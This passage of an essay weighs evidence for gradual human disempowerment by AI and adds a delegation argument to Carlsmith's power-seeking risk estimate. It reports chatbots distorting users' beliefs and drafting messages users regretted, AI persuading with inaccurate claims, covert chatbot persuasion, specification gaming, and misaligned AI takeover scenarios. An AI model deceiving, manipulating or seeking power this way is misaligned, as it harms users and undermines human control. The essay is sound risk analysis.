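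Layoffs attributed to AI are still too few to suggest that firms can do without workers. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. As Lichtenberg points out, the count leaves out jobs that firms never advertise and people they don't replace. In June, Goldman's own model put the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month. But the bank also estimated that data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 above its usual trend, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

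Job cuts attributed to AI have not grown steadily either. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May, but for only 1,265 in October. In November, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Goldman thought the layoffs were only delayed. Sceptics replied that bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. If they are right, firms can afford to employ people they could replace, so competition is weaker than the gradual disempowerment thesis requires.

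Investment in AI hardware gives the thesis somewhat more support. In the US it was $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1 per cent of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to produce more for each other and less for people, and that shift would increase spending on chips and power stations. But spending would also rise if investors expected to sell a popular new service to human customers, as the builders of the railways did.

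### A million and a half conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors looked for disempowerment in people's private lives. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

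Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a plan to clear a forest. A chatbot could tell her that the forest is worthless scrubland, pressure her into caring less about nature, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view. Each of these would disempower her in a different way, even if she kept all her legal rights.

The researchers started with 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as most technical work, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Transcripts rarely reveal what users value or what they do next, so the researchers mainly rated a conversation's *potential* to disempower the user. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret.

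| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |
| Signs that the user adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user took actions against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user made judgements against their own values | None found |

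Some users became convinced they were the target of a conspiracy and ended relationships because of it. Others sent messages Claude had drafted, then immediately regretted sending them. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the riskiest. About 8 per cent of them had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 per cent of conversations about software.

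These are rates per conversation, and the rate per person could be much higher. Suppose a user has 500 conversations a year, each with an independent 0.076 per cent chance of severe potential to distort her beliefs. Her chance of having at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.00076)^500 ≈ 32%

The worst conversations probably cluster among a few vulnerable users, which would make the share of people affected much smaller. The researchers did not follow individual users, so they could not tell whether this was the case.

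The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to disempower rose, especially after May 2025, but the researchers could not identify the cause, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users rated conversations with this potential more positively than average. This supports claim 4 of the thesis, because a company that trained its chatbot only to win approval could end up rewarding conversations that mislead people. However, when the researchers tested a model that scores answers during training, it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such answers.

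Disempowerment as Sharma and co-authors define it is less closely related to gradual disempowerment than the shared word suggests. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered by this definition. The invented country's retired tax inspectors might not be either, although the country could not take back its tax system without their skills.

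People's own accounts are more worrying. In a May 2026 Elon University survey of Americans who used language models, 39 per cent said they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers, and 22 per cent had felt manipulated (Rainie and Anderson 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Most also described benefits, such as learning new things. People who feel dependent may still be able to stop, but their answers are a reason to find out whether they can.

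### Persuasion

AI is now better than expert humans at changing people's minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In most of the experiments, participants rated a policy, discussed it in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat unrelated to politics did. AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

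AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it can write. It sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while the human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

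Five to ten months after the conversations, however, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

Participants in these experiments had also agreed to have the conversation, which few people do in daily life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more ordinary situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot for 3,160 registered voters to use for everyday tasks. For one group, it secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a policy similar to the invented country's household allowance, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Support in a hypothetical vote had moved by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. A single conversation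 in which a chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

One reason was that the subject rarely came up. After the first five weeks, the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40 per cent of the group still never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. That can't be the whole explanation. If the entire effect came from the other 60 per cent, it would average

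0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

for each of them, which is less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

These results make it less likely that a company could quietly change its users' politics through a chatbot. They are less relevant to the cultural part of the thesis, which concerns AI systems that write, rank and summarise for each other over many years. In both sets of experiments, people chose what the AI would argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that the companies that build the most persuasive systems, and decide which positions those systems will defend, could gain influence. Most people would then have less influence, but some people would still be in charge.

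### Taxes, oil and votes

Oil states offer a rough test of whether governments listen less when they need their citizens' taxes less. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He suggested that this was because governments with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for larger security forces.

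Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that oil countries differ from others in many ways, such as their history before anyone found oil, and that any of these differences could explain the pattern, so they compared each country with its own past, using some records that went back to the nineteenth century. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in many of the tests they became slightly more democratic.

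This is a better design, but Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross raised a serious problem with it in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil, so the governments there had no great windfall to make them independent of their citizens. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely after governments took control of the money.

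The later period is the better comparison with a state that lives off taxes on AI, but evidence from it mainly suggests that oil helps dictators stay in power. It does not show that oil destroys established democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Since AI is arriving in many countries that already have free elections, Norway may be as good a guide as Saudi Arabia.

An experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo, described in Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), supports the claim that taxes make citizens demand more from their government. The provincial government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods of a large city. People there became about 5 percentage points more likely to attend public meetings or submit an evaluation of the government. Introducing a new tax may change people's behaviour more than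 removing an old one, so the experiment does not prove that citizens would lose interest in government if revenue from AI replaced their taxes.

The US government is in no danger of running out of wages to tax. *Position*, the paper on token taxes, quotes a formula for the largest share of national income that a government could collect by taxing labour:

*s* / (1 + *εs*)

*s* is labour's share of income, and *ε* measures how strongly the tax base shrinks as the tax rises. If *ε* is 0.5, a made-up value chosen for convenience, the maximum in the invented country falls from 46 per cent of national income to 14 per cent. With labour's share at 52.8 per cent, the maximum is still about 42 per cent, while all US taxes come to about a quarter of GDP. Automation may reduce US tax revenue, but for now the government still has this reason to care whether people can work.

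### Decisions that governments have handed over

In the most conspicuous handover of recent years, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement in September 2025 and said it would make public tenders free of corruption. Kulveit and colleagues had predicted that governments would like using AI systems in official roles because they don't take bribes. But Rama remained legally responsible for the system and could withdraw the appointment.

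A less famous American programme is closer to cumulative delegation. In January 2026, Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, began a six-state trial in which private companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments. The companies earn a share of the money they save. A human clinician must approve every refusal, but how much this protects patients depends on how long the clinician can spend on each case. The trial also fits claim 4, since a company that earns more when requests are refused has a reason to build a system that recommends refusal.

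Elsewhere, AI tends to advise the people in power. *Who's in Charge?* mentions that some British members of parliament appear to use it to write speeches. No government in these cases is close to being able to dismiss its officials and soldiers, but the cases show that governments will delegate to save money or look honest well before AI is better than their best staff.

### Whether people will resist

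Surveys and experiments do not capture how people will react once they feel they are losing control. In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička argues that such reactions could redirect the whole process and describes several ways this might happen.

According to one argument, whom the public blames for layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. When employers blame AI for tens of thousands of job cuts in a month, they can help start a political movement even if the true cause is a weak economy. Those who lose out may then organise, and today's displaced workers include skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than nineteenth-century weavers were. People may also resist AI because it feels like a threat to their freedom.

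Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States regulates AI lightly. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Jedlička is right that a forecast should include the forces that push back, but his examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. The machines stayed, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact was often short-lived. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when they won limits on AI after a long strike, but the studios still needed writers.

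Some of the mechanisms he describes even support the thesis. He notes that early choices become hard to undo, as when the Gauge Act of 1846 settled the track width of British railways. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on the industry and who defend it. Divergence between countries would preserve human influence only where a country that kept people in charge could withstand its rivals.

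Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios "for an extended period" before sudden unrest interrupts them, and that a government might suppress the unrest and permanently settle its society's path. His critique is a strong reason not to treat uninterrupted gradual disempowerment as the default, but he doesn't identify the conditions under which people would win.

The US midterm elections in November 2026 suggest that people can still influence politics. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. But it also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favoured stricter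 safety rules did well. This counts against claim 5, which implies that firms that profit from replacing people should find it easier to buy political protection. However, those firms have replaced few people so far, so the election was a weak test of the claim.

On 30 November, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek such an agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham's main fear was AI that improves itself without human direction, which is closer to a takeover than to delegation. The agreement would do little about delegation if officials could comply by signing whatever an AI system had drafted.

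### Taking decisions back

So far, organisations that regretted automating a job have been able to reverse the decision. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later, its chief executive said that quality had suffered and that the company was recruiting people again.

Australia found it much harder to stop a simple program that most people would not call AI. From 2016, its government used automated calculations to decide that hundreds of thousands of welfare claimants owed it money, a scheme known as Robodebt. The method was unlawful, but claimants, journalists and lawyers needed more than three years to stop it. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million. Claimants won because the harm was obvious, the courts were independent, and officials could return to their earlier methods.

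Delegating to AI may erode people's skills faster than it erodes institutions. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent. This was not a randomised trial, so the drop could be due to heavier workloads or different patients. The researchers also did not test whether practice would restore the doctors' skill, so the study does not show that the loss is permanent.

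So far, only models predict a permanent loss of human influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* reports a simulation in which human capacity to govern falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if governments adopt standard safeguards. But the model assumes that institutions can't rebuild their expertise once it drops below a threshold, and no government has measured that threshold or established that it exists. Robodebt doesn't show whether a loss can be permanent, because Australia still had the staff and rules it needed to return to. A harder test would be whether a ministry that had run on AI for twenty years could rebuild its expertise if a new government gave it the money and time to train people again.

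## What delegation adds to the risk estimate, and how the premises could be changed

No ministry has yet run on AI for twenty years, so any probability that delegation would permanently take away people's influence is a guess. But Carlsmith's own figures imply a probability that his argument does not apply, and a catastrophe he did not count could add at most that much to his estimate.

### What the estimate leaves out

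Carlsmith offered his estimate as a lower bound and would have added "a percentage point or two" for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. He included delegation in neither the estimate nor that addition.

It would therefore be unfair to criticise him for claiming to cover everything, but he did write that he would feel "a *lot* less worried" if he learned that one or more of his premises were false. That makes sense for the risk from power-seeking. Whether it makes sense for the risk from delegation depends on which premise is false, since learning that alignment was easy would not have helped the invented country.

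Other researchers drew a similar boundary. In *Clarifying AI X-risk*, Kenton, Shah and colleagues (2022) sorted published accounts of AI catastrophe for the alignment team at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. They sorted the accounts by how the AI systems become misaligned and how this leads to catastrophe.

They considered two sources of misalignment. In *specification gaming*, a system exploits a flaw in what its designers reward, like the boat that circled to hit the same green blocks. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns a goal that fitted its training but fails elsewhere, like the maze-solver that looks for green arrows. Either could then lead to catastrophe through misaligned power-seeking or through the interaction of many systems.

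Kenton and colleagues classified five accounts, including Carlsmith's, as combining power-seeking with both sources of misalignment, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. Their own consensus view did the same. They classified Critch's production web and Christiano's "whimper" as risks from many interacting systems, and knew of no account that combined such systems with goal misgeneralisation.

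Their table has a row for catastrophes that many systems cause together, but every column is for misaligned systems. The invented country would fit that row but none of the columns. This omission is understandable because the table was meant to help a team choose alignment projects, but it means that even a survey designed to find gaps in the literature had no category for delegation to aligned systems.

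### The size of the gap

In 2021, Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for the six premises:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent but gave no new figures for each premise, so only the 2021 figures show how likely the argument is to fail at each one. He asked readers to hold them "very lightly". When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

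The most important branch for delegation is the one in which premises 1 and 2 are true and premise 3 is false:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 31%

This branch is six times as likely as the catastrophe Carlsmith estimated. An appendix to his report contains a shorter argument that drops the premise about incentives and uses a 35 per cent chance that alignment is much harder. The corresponding branch has a probability of 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42 per cent. It is larger because it includes worlds where APS systems are feasible but the incentives to build them are weak.

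Suppose that delegation led to permanent disempowerment in 5 per cent of the 31 per cent branch, and that this was an existential catastrophe 95 per cent of the time. It would add

0.31 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 1.5 percentage points

to the total risk. If delegation led to permanent disempowerment in 10 per cent of the branch, it would add about 3 points. The 5 and 10 per cent are invented for illustration. The 95 per cent is Carlsmith's figure for premise 6, which is probably too high if people remain comfortable. At 50 per cent, delegation would add only 0.8 or 1.6 points.

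Even so, 1.5 percentage points would raise the 2021 total by more than a quarter. For delegation to be as great a risk as Carlsmith estimated power-seeking to be, it would have to lead to permanent disempowerment in about 17 per cent of cases in the branch.

Delegation could also disempower people in the other branches. The next table uses Carlsmith's figures for the probability of each branch and invented figures for the effect of delegation. The last column again assumes a 95 per cent chance that permanent disempowerment would be catastrophic.

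| First premise to fail | Probability of the branch | Invented chance of permanent disempowerment through delegation | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: APS systems are feasible | 35% | 1% | 0.33 |
| 2: strong incentives to build them | 13% | 2% | 0.25 |
| 3: alignment is much harder | 31.2% | 5% | 1.48 |
| 4: high-impact power-seeking | 7.3% | 5% | 0.35 |
| 5: permanent disempowerment by power-seeking | 8.1% | 2% | 0.15 |

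The chances in the first two rows are low because simpler systems probably couldn't take over everything people do. The chance in the last row is low because people who had just contained a trillion-dollar AI disaster would probably be more careful about what they delegated. On these guesses, delegation adds about 2.6 points, more than half of them in the branch where premise 3 fails.

All these additions count a loss only if it becomes permanent by 2070. A slow process might take longer, but comparing its risk over two centuries with Carlsmith's 2070 figure would exaggerate its share of the total risk. A fair comparison would use the same later deadline for both, since Carlsmith notes that his estimate would rise with a later date.

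AI progress since 2021 has also made premise 1 more likely. If premises 1 and 2 each had a probability of 95 per cent and everything else stayed the same, the probability of the branch where premise 3 fails would rise to 54 per cent. Delegation in that branch would then add 2.6 or 5.1 percentage points instead of 1.5 or 3, and the product of Carlsmith's six premise probabilities would rise to about 9 per cent.

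Better alignment would change the balance between the two risks. Suppose research cut the probability of premise 3 from 40 to 20 per cent, and delegation led to permanent disempowerment in 10 per cent of the worlds where that premise was false. Leaving the other branches aside, the figures would be:

| Probability of premise 3 | Risk from power-seeking | Risk from delegation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
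| 40% | 5.1% | 3.0% | 8.1% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The research would make the world safer, but most of the remaining risk would now come from delegation. The total would rise only if delegation permanently disempowered people in more than 26 per cent of the worlds where premise 3 was false, because on Carlsmith's figures power-seeking disempowers people in 26 per cent of the worlds where the premise is true (0.65 × 0.40).

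### Critch's estimate

Andrew Critch thinks a gradual handover is far more dangerous than these guesses suggest. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put the chance of human extinction by about 2050 at 85 per cent. He attributed 35 percentage points to losing control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities. He attributed the other 50 to people gradually ceding control afterwards, as automated industries became able to sustain an economy without humans. In this second scenario, pollution, exhausted resources or war would then kill everyone.

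The 50 per cent is not directly comparable with the invented 5 or 10 per cent, because it is a share of all possible futures. Critch's estimate for the futures that avoid an early loss of control is

0.50 / 0.65 ≈ 77%

If the same figure applied to the branch where premise 3 fails, delegation there would add about 23 percentage points, more than four times Carlsmith's 2021 total. But that branch only loosely matches a world that avoids an early loss of control, which could happen even if alignment were very hard. The outcomes differ too, since Critch was estimating extinction, which is narrower than disempowerment.

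His estimate is so high partly because he expects some people to want the handover. He calls their attitude *successionism*, the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he judged that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. He expects a similar share of all people to tolerate an economy without humans and to gain power by doing so, perhaps with AI systems that obey them perfectly, until they die out too.

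That would be a catastrophe without misaligned AI, but it would be at least partly intentional. Premise 6 could still be true for everyone else, because a small minority can't choose extinction on behalf of humanity.

Much would have to happen before the private opinions of some AI developers led to everyone's death. One reader replied that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the main difficulty would be getting them to agree that it was coming. AI might help with that. Another thought that technology powerful enough to run such an economy would probably kill people quickly in some other way. Critch agreed about the next decade, but the gradual process he described would not finish until the 2040s.

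These objections make 77 per cent hard to accept, but they do not establish 5 per cent either. The calculation depends on one number for which there is almost no evidence, so stating clearly what would have to happen is more useful than arguing about the total.

### Widening premise 4

One way to bring delegation into the argument is to replace seeking power with holding it. Premise 4 might then read:

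> Some deployed APS systems will come to hold power on a scale that nobody chose, whether they sought it or people gave it to them.

Premise 5 would be that this power grows, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. The new wording would cover a tax system that people kept giving more work because it did the work well. Investigators would also not have to find out what each system was trying to do.

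However, premise 4 assumes that premise 3 is true, so changing premise 4 alone would leave out the 31 per cent branch, where delegation matters most. Including that branch would also require dropping premise 3, and with it Carlsmith's explanation of how dangerous systems come into use.

The argument would also lose the support of instrumental convergence, because a system that merely holds power may have no reason to seek more or to stop people from taking it back. Carlsmith's 40 per cent estimate for premise 5 would no longer apply either.

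The new premise 4 might also be too easy to satisfy. Once APS systems were in wide use, they would almost certainly hold more power in total than anyone had planned, and most of it might be harmless. Nearly all the doubt about the argument would then be about premise 5, which would have less support than before.

### Widening premise 3

Another approach keeps power-seeking but applies the argument to firms and states as well as AI systems. Premise 3 might read:

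> It will be much harder to create institutions that use APS systems and keep people in charge than to create ones that do not keep people in charge but still look attractive to adopters.

Premise 4 would then cover institutions that seek power in ways people did not intend, such as the automated company that bought every newspaper in its region even though each of its modules worked correctly. The phrase about looking attractive also fits delegation, since each handover in the invented country saved somebody money or trouble.

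Some of Carlsmith's evidence would still apply. He worries about proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people really want, and two of his examples involve no AI. Railway builders paid by the mile laid unnecessary track, and people paid for dead cobras bred more cobras. He also worries about training methods that select systems for good performance without controlling their goals. Markets similarly keep the firms that make a profit, whatever else those firms do.

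Other evidence would be less relevant. Carlsmith mentions simulated creatures that evolved in a world where trees hid them from predators. They became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them. This illustrates well how a selection process can produce agents with the wrong goals, but we can learn little from it about how hard it is to keep people in charge of a ministry.

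Instrumental convergence would support the new argument only for institutions that plan, such as an automated firm with a single strategy. It gives no reason to expect power-seeking from a market or a culture, so the argument would still leave out much of gradual disempowerment. It would also be unclear whose intentions count when nobody designed the institution.

It would be a mistake to raise the probability of premise 3 without reconsidering the others. Carlsmith's figures for premises 4 and 5 assume that misaligned APS systems are tempting to deploy, but many of the scenarios that the wider premise adds would have well-aligned systems and badly run institutions. If the wider premise had a probability of 80 per cent, the product would double to about 10 per cent, but this calculation would apply his figures to scenarios they do not cover.

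### Adding a second argument

The best repair is to leave Carlsmith's premises as they are and put a second argument beside them. Using the claims of Kulveit and colleagues, it might run:

1. By 2070, AI systems will be able to do most of the work and make most of the decisions through which people now influence the economy, culture and the state.
2. People and institutions will have strong incentives to give these systems authority.
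3. They will delegate so much that societal systems hardly need people's work or cooperation.
4. Voting, ownership and other explicit influence will not make up for the loss.
5. People will be permanently unable to recover their influence, for reasons other than misaligned power-seeking.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe that people did not choose.

As in Carlsmith's argument, each premise assumes the ones before it. A reader who doubts that AI systems will seek power can reject his premise 4 and still take the delegation argument seriously. Another reader might accept his argument but think that voters could always reverse delegation, and both can state their views without stretching the meaning of any term.

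The list leaves out one claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that AI may pursue harmful incentives more effectively than people do. If so, the resulting society could be much worse, which supports premise 6, but people could lose their influence even if this claim is false.

Carlsmith's argument still depends on instrumental convergence, but the delegation argument doesn't use it. Competition and lower costs can explain why the process starts, but without instrumental convergence it is harder to explain why the process cannot be undone. Premise 5 has to rely on factors such as rival countries, lost knowledge and owners who oppose reform, and none of these has yet been shown to make a loss permanent. This is the weakest part of the argument, and stating it as a separate premise makes the weakness easy to see.

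*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar pathway in four stages: people transfer important authority to AI, their ability to influence events erodes, they lose every realistic means of restoring it, and their disempowerment becomes permanent. The paper gives no probabilities and states that each step needs its own evidence. The six premises above also include the incentives at the start and the question of choice at the end.

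Six premises may be too many for a reliable estimate. Carlsmith warns that people are often reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product. Someone who gave every premise 80 per cent would get 26 per cent with six premises but 51 per cent with three. Carlsmith checked for this with a shorter, three-premise argument, which also gave about 5 per cent. A similar check on the delegation argument could use one premise about what AI can do, one about how much people will delegate, and one about whether the result will be a permanent catastrophe.

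### Counting mixed cases once

With two arguments, it becomes possible to count the same catastrophe twice. Delegation can make a takeover easier, so some catastrophes will involve both. If A is a catastrophe that involves misaligned power-seeking and D is one that involves delegation, then

P(A or D) = P(A) + P(D) − P(A and D)

If A has a probability of 5 per cent, D has 4 per cent, and a catastrophe that is both has 2 per cent, the total is 7 per cent, because adding 5 and 4 counts the overlap twice.

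Assigning each case to only one of the two arguments avoids the subtraction. Critch counts an extinction as loss of control if a loss of control caused it, even if automated industries did the killing, and his 50 per cent covers only the remaining extinctions. Cases here could be sorted similarly, by whether misaligned systems or something else removed the last realistic chance of recovery.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the total differently, into existential outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe, such as a war or the collapse of infrastructure, and those that do not. It gives gradual disempowerment as a possible example of the second group, and notes that ignoring this group means assuming its probability is zero.

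Dividing cases by whether there was a disaster differs from dividing them by whether AI sought power. A quiet takeover by misaligned systems might involve no disaster, which would put it in the same group as delegation, while delegation that ended in a war would count as a disaster. Adding Carlsmith's 5 per cent to an estimate for the group without a disaster could therefore count the quiet takeover twice.

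The additions of 1.5 and 3 points calculated earlier don't overlap with Carlsmith's 5 per cent, because they require premise 3 to be false and his figure requires it to be true. They could overlap with the extra point or two he allowed for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises. For example, even if alignment is easy in general, one careless firm might release a misaligned system into an economy that people had almost entirely handed over to AI. That case could fall under either addition, so it should be counted only once.
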